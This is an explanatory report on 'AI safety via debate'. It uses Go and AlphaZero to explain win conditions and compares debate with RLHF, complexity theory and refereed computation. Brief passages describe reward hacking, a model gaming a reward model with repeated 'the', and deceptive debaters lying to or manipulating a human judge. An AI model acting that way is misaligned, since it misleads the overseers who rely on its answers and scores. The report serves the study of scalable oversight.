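# AI safety via debate as a way to give open-ended questions a win condition

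## Why can a beginner judge a game between superhuman Go programs?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that are too hard for their human supervisors to answer, or even to check answers to, without help. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for their answers in front of a human judge, who picks a winner, and each system is trained to win. The method is part of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend.

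People normally supervise a program by demonstrating the task or judging the program's attempts. A person who wants a program to classify images can label some images and have the program imitate the labels. A person who wants a simulated robot to do a backflip probably can't demonstrate one with the robot's joints, but can recognise a good backflip and reward it. Irving and colleagues wanted to handle tasks where neither method works, because the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice.

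*AI safety via debate* uses Go as a model for supervising answers that people can't judge directly. Suppose AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go at a superhuman level, recommends a move. A beginner can't tell whether the move is good, and neither can anyone much weaker than AlphaZero. But a second copy of AlphaZero can reply with a countermove, the first copy can reply to that, and so on until the game is over. Then the beginner can count the board and see who won. Whether something similar could work for questions in ordinary language depends on why it works in Go.

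### Counting a finished board

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections, called points, of a 19-by-19 grid. A group of stones with no empty point next to it comes off the board. Each player tries to control more of the board than the other. Stones never move once placed, and the consequences of a placement often show only much later, which is a large part of why the game is hard. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on machine learning and games, Plaat (2026) gives figures of about 250 possible moves in a typical position and about 10^170 positions in total.

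Ending the game and scoring it are simple by comparison. John Tromp and Bill Taylor, in *The game of Go*, give a version of the rules spare enough for a computer. The game ends when both players pass, one after the other. A player's score is the number of points her stones occupy plus the number of empty points that reach only her colour. An empty point "reaches" a colour if a path of adjacent empty points leads from it to a stone of that colour. The higher score wins. (White, who moves second, often gets a fixed bonus, and a bonus such as 5.5 rules out ties.)

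A 9-by-9 Go board has 81 points. Suppose a game ends with Black's stones and the empty points they enclose covering 44 points, White's covering 36, and one empty point touching both colours, which counts for neither player. If White gets no bonus, Black wins by 8. The order and quality of the moves don't affect this count. It is therefore a *win condition*, which here means a rule that decides who won a finished game without anyone having to judge how well it was played.

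Some versions of Go have a win condition that is harder to check. Human players usually stop once both can see which stones are doomed, and remove those "dead" stones before counting. Under Japanese rules, deciding which stones are dead means working out what would happen if both sides played perfectly from there, which a beginner can't do. Under Tromp and Taylor's rules, removing dead stones is only an optional shortcut. After two passes, the players may agree on which points to empty. If they don't agree, they can play on, and after four consecutive passes the board is counted exactly as it stands. Players can therefore settle a dispute about the quality of a position by playing more moves, though this makes the game longer and duller.

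### Optimal play and the value of a game

Go is a *zero-sum game*, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, the two results always add up to zero. So neither player has a reason to help the other, and when planning, each can assume that a strong opponent will make the most damaging move available.

The game below, which uses numbers from Plaat, is small enough to solve by hand and shows the consequences. Black moves once, White replies once, and the game is over. The last column gives Black's winning margin in points.

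| Black's move | White's reply | Black wins by |
|---|---|---|
| Left | A | 3 |
| Left | B | 6 |
| Right | C | 2 |
| Right | D | unknown |

We can solve it by working backward from the end. If Black goes left, White will choose A and limit the margin to 3. If Black goes right, White can choose C and limit it to 2, so going right is worth at most 2 to Black, whatever number is in the last row. Black should therefore go left, and wins by 3 if both sides play their best.

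That 3 is the *value* of the game. By going left Black secures at least 3 no matter what White does, and by answering with A or C White makes sure that Black never gets more than 3. Play of this kind, which no opponent can exploit, is *optimal play*, and in a two-player zero-sum game it fixes the result. The same procedure works for a tree of any size. Writing v(s) for the value of a position s:

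- if the game is over at s, v(s) is the score;
- if Black is to move, v(s) is the largest value among the positions Black can move to;
- if White is to move, v(s) is the smallest value among the positions White can move to.

The small tree also shows that a single result is weak evidence about a move. If Black wrongly goes right and White answers with C, Black still wins by 2. The count is correct, but you can't tell from it that going left was better. Proving which first move is best takes a larger part of the tree, though not all of it, since the solution above never needed the unknown number. For a tree with w moves at each of d turns, Plaat gives the minimum number of final positions needed to prove the value as w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1, where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. With ten moves at each of six turns, there are a million final positions, but the right 1,999 are enough.

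Researchers have used computers to carry out a proof of this sort for checkers, which has about 10^18 positions, and found that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Go has far too many positions to do the same. The same backward reasoning implies that its opening position has a value, but a program has to play well without access to that value.

### How AlphaZero learns from results

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol four games to one. A later DeepMind program, AlphaZero, learns by *self-play*, playing against itself and learning from the results. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero starts from random play and needs no human games.

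The program is built around a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. Given a position s, the network outputs a list **p** of probabilities, one for each move, and a number v that estimates how the game will end for the player to move. Training repeats a loop.

1. *Search.* From the current position the program runs 800 simulated continuations. Each one favours moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet tried often. The outcome is a second list of move probabilities, **π**, based on how often the search visited each move.
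2. *Play.* The program picks a move according to **π**, then does the same for the other side, and carries on until the game ends.
3. *Score.* The rules convert the final position into a result z: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw in games that allow one.
4. *Update.* The program adjusts θ so as to reduce the quantity

 l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

 for positions from the games it has played, and the updated network plays the next games.

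The first term of the formula is large when the network's forecast v was far from the actual result, so reducing it improves the forecasts. Reducing the second term brings the network's initial move probabilities **p** closer to the search's probabilities **π**, which are usually better because the search looks ahead and the raw network does not. As the network gradually learns from the search, each new search starts from better probabilities. The third term keeps the parameters from growing too large.

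AlphaZero trained for 34 hours on 21 million games of Go, generated by 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. After eight hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol.

The network produces **p** and v, and it also guides the search that produces **π**. Only z comes from outside the network, from the rules of the game. The search also uses the rules to score a position when a simulated continuation reaches the end of a game. Silver and colleagues list all the knowledge of the games that they built in, and none of it concerns which moves are good. Almost all of it is the rules, which determine which moves are legal, when the game is over, and who has won. Beyond the rules, the network's layout matches the grid of the board, the typical number of legal moves sets the amount of random exploration, and the program cuts off overlong games of Go and scores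 them by Tromp and Taylor's rules.

A single +1 at the end of a long game gives a program little to learn from, because it doesn't show which moves deserve the credit. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses Go to illustrate this "credit assignment problem". Self-play makes up for it by producing millions of games. Poor moves turn up more often on the losing side, and the forecasts come to reflect that. The resulting play is very strong but not optimal, and people have since found ways to exploit strong Go programs trained this way.

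### The oracle problem

AlphaZero avoids what software testers call the *oracle problem*, the difficulty of checking a program's output when no available source gives the right one. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test, and traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. A tester can check a program that squares numbers by multiplying the input by itself and comparing the results. But a tester checking a simulation of the airflow over a new kind of wing may have nothing to compare the output with, because people wrote the program to find an answer they didn't know. When no automatic check works, the last resort is a human who looks at the output and decides whether it is right.

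Barr and colleagues measure any actual oracle against *ground truth*, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. They say that nobody has access to the ground truth outside trivial cases. In AI experiments, "ground truth" usually just means the correct answer to a test question, which the experimenters know independently of the system they are testing and of its judge.

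In these terms, "What is the best move here?" has a severe oracle problem, while "Who won this game?" has none. Because the rules define winning by the final count, the count is a sound and complete test of who won. AlphaZero's designers based all of its training on who won each game, so nobody had to work out the best move in any position.

The question "Which player is stronger?" falls between the two. Irving and colleagues point out that an amateur can watch two professionals play one game and estimate which is better, since the winner probably is. This estimate is less reliable when the players are close in strength. In a 100-game Go match that Silver and colleagues ran between AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero won 60 games and lost 40. A spectator who watched one of those games at random and judged its winner to be the stronger player would have had a 40% chance of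 choosing AlphaGo Zero, which lost the match.

But playing more games fixes this. If the stronger program wins each game with probability 0.6 and the games are independent, it wins a 101-game series about 98% of the time. Barr and colleagues make the general point that an oracle that gives only probable answers can deliver any degree of confidence if it does appreciably better than a coin flip and is consulted enough times. Silver and colleagues tracked AlphaZero's progress this way, using Elo, the chess rating system that estimates playing strength from game results alone.

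### A question with nothing to count

Irving and colleagues give "Should we interview Eve?" as an example question, along with Eve's résumé and links to her past work. Suppose an AI system answers yes. If the company ignores the advice, nobody finds out how the interview would have gone. If it interviews Eve and hires her, her first year will depend on her manager, her project and luck, and her colleagues may still disagree about whether it was a success. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession, but an assessment of Eve has no fixed end, because someone can always call another of her references.

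Leike and colleagues say this is generally true of work outside games. An Atari game has a score and a board game has a winner, but answering emails or running a business has neither, and the objective is available only indirectly, through what the user intends. Their example of what is lost without a score or a winner is AlphaGo's Move 37, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. Go players can judge an odd-looking move by the count at the end of the game, but there is no such count for an odd-looking recommendation about Eve, which could be an insight or a malfunction.

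The usual substitute has been to ask people what they prefer. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known through ChatGPT. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing people two responses and asking which is better, and train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

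In the standard version the reward model gives each response a score r, and developers fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Silver and colleagues used the same curve, up to a scaling constant, to turn match results into Elo ratings, but the rules of Go, rather than a person's impression, decided each of their comparisons.

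*RLHF is just barely RL*, a short polemic by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2024), is about how much that matters. Karpathy imagines training AlphaGo by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human labelers look at two Go positions and say which they like better. After perhaps 100,000 such comparisons, a reward model learns to imitate their "vibe check", and AlphaGo learns to play moves that lead to positions the reward model scores highly. Karpathy sees two problems with this. The first is that liking a position isn't the same as winning from it, so the target may mislead. The second, which he considers worse, is that the reward model is a huge network that has seen only a limited range of positions, so a program that searches hard for high scores will find strange positions that are bad but score very well.

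The second defect is a case of *reward hacking*, scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Karpathy describes how a language model trained for too long against a reward model may also start answering prompts with "The the the the the the", because the reward model, for some reason, rates that highly. Developers therefore stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps, whereas AlphaZero trained for 700,000.

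The Go version is only a thought experiment, and Karpathy claims only that AlphaGo "would not have worked nearly as well". The claim that it would never have become superhuman goes slightly further, but seems likely. A reward model can average out individual labelers' random mistakes and become somewhat better than any one of them, but if most labelers misread a type of position, the model will learn to misread it too. And if training has to stop early, the program has little room to improve.

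Karpathy nonetheless thought RLHF worth doing because judging is often easier than producing. Most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but could pick the best of five. Leike and colleagues base their research programme partly on the same assumption. In Go, whether it holds depends on how far the game has progressed. Judging which of two half-finished positions is better takes much of a strong player's skill, while working out who won a finished game takes arithmetic. The imagined labelers fail because they have to judge unfinished games. Debate, as proposed by Irving and colleagues, is meant to carry a question like the one about Eve forward until the judge's remaining task is easy.

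Karpathy wrote in his August 2024 post that nobody had convincingly shown reinforcement learning with real rewards for language models in an open domain and at scale. Developers have since made it routine wherever a mechanical check exists. They compare a mathematical answer with the known one, run code against tests, or put a formal proof through a proof checker. In 2026 they combine such checks with reward models trained on preferences and with language models that grade answers against written criteria. Karpathy gave rewriting Java code in Python as an example of a task with no objective reward, but a good set of tests now supplies a usable one. The reward for a joke, or for the decision about Eve, is still somebody's opinion or a model's imitation of it.

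## How did the 2018 proposal turn a question into a game?

### From explanations of explanations to a zero-sum game

Debate grew out of *amplification*, Christiano's earlier proposal for supervising AI on questions that people can't answer directly. A person breaks such a question into easier subquestions, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the results to answer the original question. Developers then train the system to give the combined answer by itself, so it can help with harder questions in the next round.

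In *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Irving recalls worrying that spelling out so much reasoning would be inefficient, and that amplification would lose out to faster, less safe methods. Irving was also stuck on a related problem. If people can't tell whether an AI system's answers are good, developers could train a second system to explain them. But people might not understand the explanations either, so they would need a third system, and so on. Irving felt these additions were like "ridiculous epicycles".

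AlphaGo helped with both problems. It searched explicitly through possible continuations, during both training and matches, and played better than anyone in the world, so explicit reasoning didn't have to be a handicap. It also suggested a better role for the explainers. Suppose the second system is rewarded for finding flaws in the answer, and the third for finding flaws in those criticisms. The third system is then defending the answer, like the first, so two opponents taking turns can replace the endless series of explainers. Machine learning was already very good at two-player zero-sum games. Irving gave 80,000 Hours much the same account in 2026, and said AlphaGo had given the researchers "some emotional licence" to build alignment methods on explicit reasoning.

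Christiano's 2017 post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* had already connected amplification with AlphaZero's predecessor. When Irving and colleagues discussed the debate paper with readers of the forum LessWrong, Christiano recalled a 2015 argument for debate. The argument was that an error may lie so deep in a tree of subquestions that training by amplification never reaches it, but a debater who can win by exposing the error has a reason to steer the discussion there.

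Irving gives an example of such an error, in which people assess a job candidate by amplification. None of them wants to be racist, but the candidate's name subtly affects how they answer each subquestion, and nobody thinks to ask whether it does. In amplification they have to come up with that question themselves, whereas in debate an opponent looking for weaknesses can raise it.

### The rules

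Irving and colleagues define the game in five steps:

1. Both players see the question.
2. Each player states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The players take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each player tries to maximise its probability of winning.

The judge's decision, called the *verdict*, serves as the score. The judge needs an instruction for reaching it, and the paper suggests "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

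Irving and colleagues add two rules for cases that sentence leaves open. A player may answer that nobody can know, but must argue successfully that the ignorance is justified, because otherwise this answer would win every debate. A player also loses if one of their arguments is refuted, even if they gave several others. In competitive debating between people, a team loses credit for leaving any of the other side's points unanswered, but if AI debaters had to answer everything, their debates would become far too long for a judge to follow. Irving and colleagues say that judges may find it unintuitive for a single refutation to decide the debate. A judge persuaded by one argument may go on believing it after the player's other argument has been refuted.

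The rules let each debater pick its own answer, so both can pick the correct one. The *honest player* is the debater arguing for the correct answer. To test whether honesty wins, researchers often make the other player argue for a wrong answer.

Because only one player can win, each has a reason to expose the other's lies. Rewarding both players whenever both are honest might reduce the apparent danger of training AI systems to be as convincing as possible, but it would require a way of recognising honesty, which the developers lack. Without one, the players could collect the shared reward by telling lies that agree with each other.

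People also can't judge nearly as many debates as the 21 million games AlphaZero needed. Irving and colleagues therefore propose training a model to predict human verdicts. The model would judge most of the debates, and people would judge some of the same ones as a check. It resembles the reward model in RLHF, except that it predicts who won an argument rather than which response people prefer. It can be weaker than the debaters as long as judging is easier than debating. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving lists this assumption among the method's unresolved concerns, because if the judge model has to reach human level first, developers must solve the alignment problem for the judge before they can start on the debaters.

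Answers can be much longer than the debate about them. Irving imagines asking two debaters to each write a book on metaethics and then argue about which is better. If one debater has hidden a malicious argument in the middle of a 300-page book, the opponent only has to point to it, and the judge doesn't have to read the whole book.

### Alaska or Bali?

The paper's main example is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. The judge, who is the person going on vacation, thinks Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then takes the lead by pointing out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks, which puts him ahead again. Irving and Amanda Askell finish the example in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), where Bob wins because Alice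 can't think of anything to add.

If the judge could reliably pick the better of any two destinations, two moves would be enough. Bob could beat any choice but the best by naming a better one, so Alice would have to open with the best. The debate needs more moves because the judge can't compare Alaska and Bali without facts she has forgotten or never knew. Each move gives her something smaller to decide. "Is Bali better than Alaska?" becomes "Can I get to Bali?" and then "How long does a passport take?", which she can look up. A path of point and counterpoint like this is a *line of argument*, and the small claim at its end, which the judge must decide directly, is the *final check*.

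The judge hears very little of what could be said about the two places. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* includes a partial tree of the possible debates, in which Alice has four objections to Bali: it's too hot, the flight takes longer, the judge has no passport, and she hates jet lag. If Alice had chosen the heat, she would have lost that debate too. Bob could have replied that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. Alice could then have said that Alaska is pleasantly warm in the summer, and Bob that it's January.

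Bob deserves to win only if each of the four objections has a good reply, and the judge has heard a reply to just one. But Alice chose that objection. If she is good at predicting which objections will succeed, she chose the most promising one, so if it fails, the others would have failed too. The judge can therefore treat a single line of argument as evidence about the whole tree. This inference depends on Alice's skill. In the small Go tree of the previous section, Black could choose the wrong move and still win, and a debate between poor debaters can mislead the judge in the same way.

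Now suppose that Alice, instead of bringing up the passport, had said "Wait, no... Hawaii!" By the paper's rules Bob should win, even if Hawaii is the best of the three, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. One LessWrong reader asked what happens to a debater who honestly reconsiders, and that debater loses too. Penalising people for changing their minds would be perverse in an ordinary conversation, but this rule is meant to shape behaviour over many rounds of training. A system that loses whenever it abandons its first answer has a reason to reconsider before it answers. Without this penalty, a player could escape every refutation by moving to a new claim. In a small experiment with images of digits, Irving and colleagues found that liars did much worse when they had to commit to one lie in advance.

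Even if the judge already feels sure, the debate continues until one player no longer expects to change her mind and resigns, much as a game of Go ends when neither player wants to add a stone. She might have felt sure of Bali after the second move, having forgotten about her passport, and sure of Alaska after the third, not knowing about the expedited service. If her opinion still changes with every statement when the debate reaches its limit, the method isn't working. Researchers can test for this by asking judges for their opinion after each statement.

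The same LessWrong reader said the example was unrealistic, because Alice would hardly bring up the passport knowing Bob had such a good reply. Irving agreed that it was too simple and suggested thinking about equally short debates with better counterarguments. If Bali is the right answer and both players play optimally, both say Bali and have nothing to argue about, since a player who disagreed with a true answer would lose. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* predicts that ties will be common between strong players if telling the truth is the winning strategy. The refutation of Alaska matters mainly in training, where it teaches the system not to give that answer. Irving thought the important uncertainty was what happens near such a tie, since two players might also settle on the same slightly wrong answer.

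### AlphaZero as a debater

The Go example in the previous section has the same structure. AlphaZero's recommended move is the opening answer, the countermoves and replies are the line of argument, and the count is the final check. Irving and colleagues say that AlphaZero can be viewed as a case of debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. Two players could play a game of Go as a debate over whether the first player can win.

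The table matches the parts of Go with the parts of debate. The row in bold is the one that changes in kind.

| | Go | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | The stones on the board | The question and any background material |
| Players | Two copies of AlphaZero | Two copies of an AI system |
| First move | The recommended move | The opening answer |
| Later moves | More stones | Short statements |
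| Everything that could happen | The tree of possible games | The tree of possible arguments |
| Rules | Where and when a player may place a stone | Who speaks when, how long and how often |
| End | Both players pass | A player resigns or the statements run out |
| **Scorer** | **A count, which by definition settles who won** | **A judge, who decides which player said the most useful true thing** |
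| Score | +1 or −1 | The verdict, as +1 or −1 |
| Compensation for moving second | Extra points, such as 6.5 | Nothing agreed |

Correctly counting the score in Go always identifies the winner, but a debate judge can pick the wrong one, because the judge is trying to find out something that was true or false before the debate began. Most of the other differences between Go and debate are matters of degree. For example, there are far more possible sentences than legal Go moves.

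Irving and colleagues write that the comparison with AlphaZero gives them confidence that debate can reach superhuman performance. This seems reasonable for the players, since AlphaZero became superhuman by playing against itself. But AlphaZero's games were always scored correctly, so its success isn't evidence about what happens when the scorer sometimes makes mistakes.

Replacing the count with a judge also affects other rows of the table. In Go, the second player's extra points, known as *komi*, are added to their total, but a judge who only names a winner gives no total to add them to. Irving and colleagues consider asking judges for finer scores, but aren't sure how to do so. If speaking order turns out to matter, the players could make their statements simultaneously or debate each question twice with the order reversed, which would double the judge's work.

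Unlike Go players, who know exactly how the game will be scored, debaters have to guess what the judge is thinking. In an all-human debate on a question in theoretical computer science, Geoffrey Irving argued the honest side. The judge misunderstood his framing of the question but said little, so nobody corrected the misunderstanding, and the honest side's case seemed harder than it was. Irving later told Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that the silent judge of the 2018 rules was a mistake, and that judges need to ask questions and say what they currently believe. He expects this to emerge naturally in training, because a debater who wants to win has a reason to ask what the judge believes while there is still time to change strategy.

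A dishonest player could use the same information to manipulate the judge. Irving thinks the benefits clearly outweigh this risk, and wouldn't feel safe relying on a malicious debater's ignorance of the judge anyway.

### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Debate's usefulness depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

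*AI safety via debate* illustrates its proposal with a game played informally. Two people can see a photograph and the judge can't. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat, and Bob says that it shows a dog. They can say anything they like, but each may reveal only one pixel of the photograph to the judge. Alice marks a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that, so he says it's a blade of grass with a dog playing in it. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another lie that fits his first two and everything else in the picture. When Bob runs out of plausible replies, Alice reveals the disputed pixel and wins.

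The honest player usually won these games, even though the researchers usually gave the liar a fair chance by limiting how fast the judge could ask for information. But the games were informal, and the photograph gave Alice an unlimited supply of facts that Bob's story had to fit. Irving and colleagues say it is an empirical question whether the claim holds in any particular setting. Irving still considers the question open, and told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that a liar may be able to win with an argument so complicated that neither side can find the flaw.

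If the claim is true, Irving and colleagues hope for three further things. One is that at every *Nash equilibrium* of the game, both players try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and look for details and counterarguments that the other has missed. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, which in a two-player zero-sum game amounts to optimal play.

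In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving uses Go to explain how a contest could produce good answers. Each game has a winner and a loser, but all the games people have played add up to a joint search for the best moves. In the same way, debaters who compete only to win could together find the best answers. The comparison works only if debaters who are right tend to win, as Go players who make good moves do.

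"AI safety via debate" also expresses the hope that self-play or a similar method can find strategies close to an equilibrium, and that training will be stable once it gets there. AlphaZero's results are encouraging, but no theory guarantees either outcome.

Irving and colleagues also hope that systems trained by debate will be about as capable as systems trained without any safety measures, since developers would otherwise be tempted not to use debate. Debate doesn't restrict how developers build the network, but it uses more computation than training a system to answer directly, and a system may need extra capacity to argue well in addition to knowing the answer. Irving and colleagues reply that looking for objections to your own answer is a good way to think, and that a strong enough system might do it without being trained to.

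### Using the answer without the debate

After training, the developers don't have to run a debate for every answer. They can stop after step 2, when the system gives its opening answer, because training has rewarded opening answers that hold up against an opponent. Similarly, a trained Go program can recommend a move without anyone playing out the rest of the game.

This way of using the system takes the least work, but nobody checks the individual answer, so the user has to trust the training. Irving describes two more careful options in the Future of Life Institute interview. The system can run, say, a thousand debates on the question, with the model that predicts human verdicts as judge, which gives more evidence about the answer. Or the user can act as judge and explore some of the debates, which also shows her the reasons for the answer.

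The same approach can also produce actions if the question is always "What should the system do next?" and the system carries out the first move each time. Irving would rather start with slower decisions that leave a minute or so for debate than with tasks such as driving, which leave time only for the first move.

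## When does winning the game prove the answer true?

Irving and colleagues leave it to experiments to show whether lying is harder than refuting a lie when the judge is a person, but they have a proof for an idealised debate. In this version, the players have unlimited computing power and the judge is a computer program called H. After the last statement, H outputs 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no", and it is always right about the small claim it has to judge. H is also fast enough to run in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For a question of length n, n² or n³ steps would qualify, but 2ⁿ would not.

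### Adding moves to the formula

Without a debate, H has to answer the question q by itself, and its answer is H(q). The yes-or-no questions that fast programs can answer this way form the class P. "Is this number prime?" belongs to P, even for numbers with thousands of digits.

Now let one player, Alice, make a statement x before H decides. Suppose the question is whether you can colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Finding such a colouring may take extremely long, but H can check one that Alice supplies just by looking at each border. The answer is yes if there is an x for which H outputs 1, written ∃x H(q, x). Questions of this kind form the class NP. Nobody has proved that NP contains anything outside P, though nearly all computer scientists think it does.

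Bob now joins the game. He wants H to output 0 and can reply to Alice with a statement y. The answer is yes if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means "there is an x such that, for every y, H outputs 1". The small Go tree at the start of this report has this form. Black can win by at least 3 if Black has a move (∃x) after which every reply by White (∀y) leaves a margin of 3 or more. Going left is such a move, since White's replies leave margins of 3 and 6. H only has to check whether the final margin is at least 3.

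Each extra statement adds another ∃ or ∀. Irving and colleagues match the steps with ways of training an AI system:

| Statements | Formula | Class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Imitating correct answers |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Rewarding answers that the judge can check |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | A game of two moves |
| n (fixed) | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP | A game of n moves |
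| Growing with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE | A game of variable length |

In the last row, the number of statements may grow as a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of *memory*, however long it takes. For example, a program can step through 2¹⁰⁰ cases one at a time while storing little more than which case it has reached. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is in PSPACE. So is simulating a physical system for an exponential number of steps, as long as the system's state at any moment has a reasonably short description.

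### The theorem and its proof

Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements solves the problem.

"AI safety via debate" gives a two-sentence proof. By a textbook result, every problem in PSPACE has a fast program H such that the answer to a question q is yes exactly when ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) is true. A debate therefore gives the right answer if H is the judge, Alice picks x₀, x₂ and so on, and Bob picks the rest.

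The second step follows because, if the formula is true, Alice has a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a next statement, and so on until H outputs 1. If the formula is false, Bob can always force H to output 0. This is the backward reasoning used for Go. With scores of 1 and 0, ∃ corresponds to choosing the largest available value and ∀ to choosing the smallest, so the value of the game is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false.

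*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches an argument for the textbook result. In it, a program uses little memory but runs for an exponentially long time, and Alice claims that it ends by printing "yes". She states what the program's memory contains halfway through the run, and Bob says which half of the run she has misdescribed. They then repeat this with the half he picked. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so a polynomial number of rounds reduces an exponentially long run to a single step, which H can check.

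The mathematics is much older than the debate proposal. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of unlimited players convincing a fast judge to 1981 work by Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer. They studied *alternating Turing machines*, imaginary computers with two kinds of branching step. At an ∃ step, the machine accepts if at least one branch accepts, and at a ∀ step, it accepts only if all branches do. The problems such a machine can solve in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE.

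Irving and colleagues added the connection to training. They call the result an analogy and don't expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They argue that the judge's ability doesn't have to limit the answers. In principle, the limits could be how capable the models are and how well developers can train them.

### Is 7 the right number of primes?

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). For larger numbers, a list of the primes would be too long for Bob to show the judge, so the rules instead require Alice to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. Bob picks the half he disputes, and Alice has to split her count for that half in the same way.

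| Range | Alice's total | Alice's split | True split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 0 and 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | Neither is prime | 9 |

At each row the judge checks that Alice's two numbers add up to her total. If they don't, she loses at once. If they do but the total is false, at least one of the two numbers must also be false, so Alice can only choose where to put the error, and Bob always has something to dispute. After four splits she has to claim that 9 is prime, and the judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3 and declares Bob the winner.

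Alice's best opening is the correct count. If she had given it, six, and split her totals truthfully, Bob could not have won, because every claim he could dispute would have been true.

The judge's work grows very slowly as the range of numbers gets larger. To count the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, the players need 100 splits, and the judge does 100 additions and checks whether one number is prime. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, about a million billion.

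To win, though, Bob has to dispute a false claim at every split. If he had disputed Alice's claim of four primes in 1–8, which is true, she could have told the truth from then on and won with a false total. Picking sides at random, he would have reached the 9 only one time in sixteen, and in a debate with 100 splits he would have practically no chance of winning. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that Bob has unlimited computing power, which real players lack.

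### Disputes settled by running one step

Computer scientists have built working versions of this game for a more practical problem, which is how to check the result when you pay someone to run a program that is too large to run yourself. In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) have the client hire several servers. If the servers disagree, the client referees the dispute and is guaranteed to find the right answer as long as at least one server is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be honest.

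The method works because two computers that start the same program in the same state and finish with different results must have diverged at some step. The referee finds that step by repeated halving and then runs it. To avoid sending their entire memory each time, the servers send a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the data. Finding two sets of data with the same fingerprint is practically impossible, so a server can't later claim different data. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the program's running time. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype called Quin for ordinary Windows programs, tested it on commercial cloud servers, and found it practical.

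*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to AI training, where a provider might be tempted to train a model for less time than the customer paid for. The referee finds the training step at which two providers' results diverged, then the first operation within that step where they differ, such as a matrix multiplication, and recomputes only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

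It also requires honest providers' results to match down to the last bit, and normally they don't. Computers round off as they add, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add in different orders. Two honest providers could therefore end up in a dispute that neither deserves to lose. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that fixes the order of operations, but it makes a small language model run about 60% slower on one common type of chip. Irving and colleagues' halving game for simulations likewise works only if each step has a single correct outcome.

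The largest systems of this kind protect money. The Arbitrum network processes transactions separately from Ethereum, a bigger blockchain, and reports the results to it. Ethereum could check the reports by rerunning all the transactions, but this would be very expensive. Instead, a participant posts a claimed result along with a deposit, and the result stands unless somebody challenges it in time.

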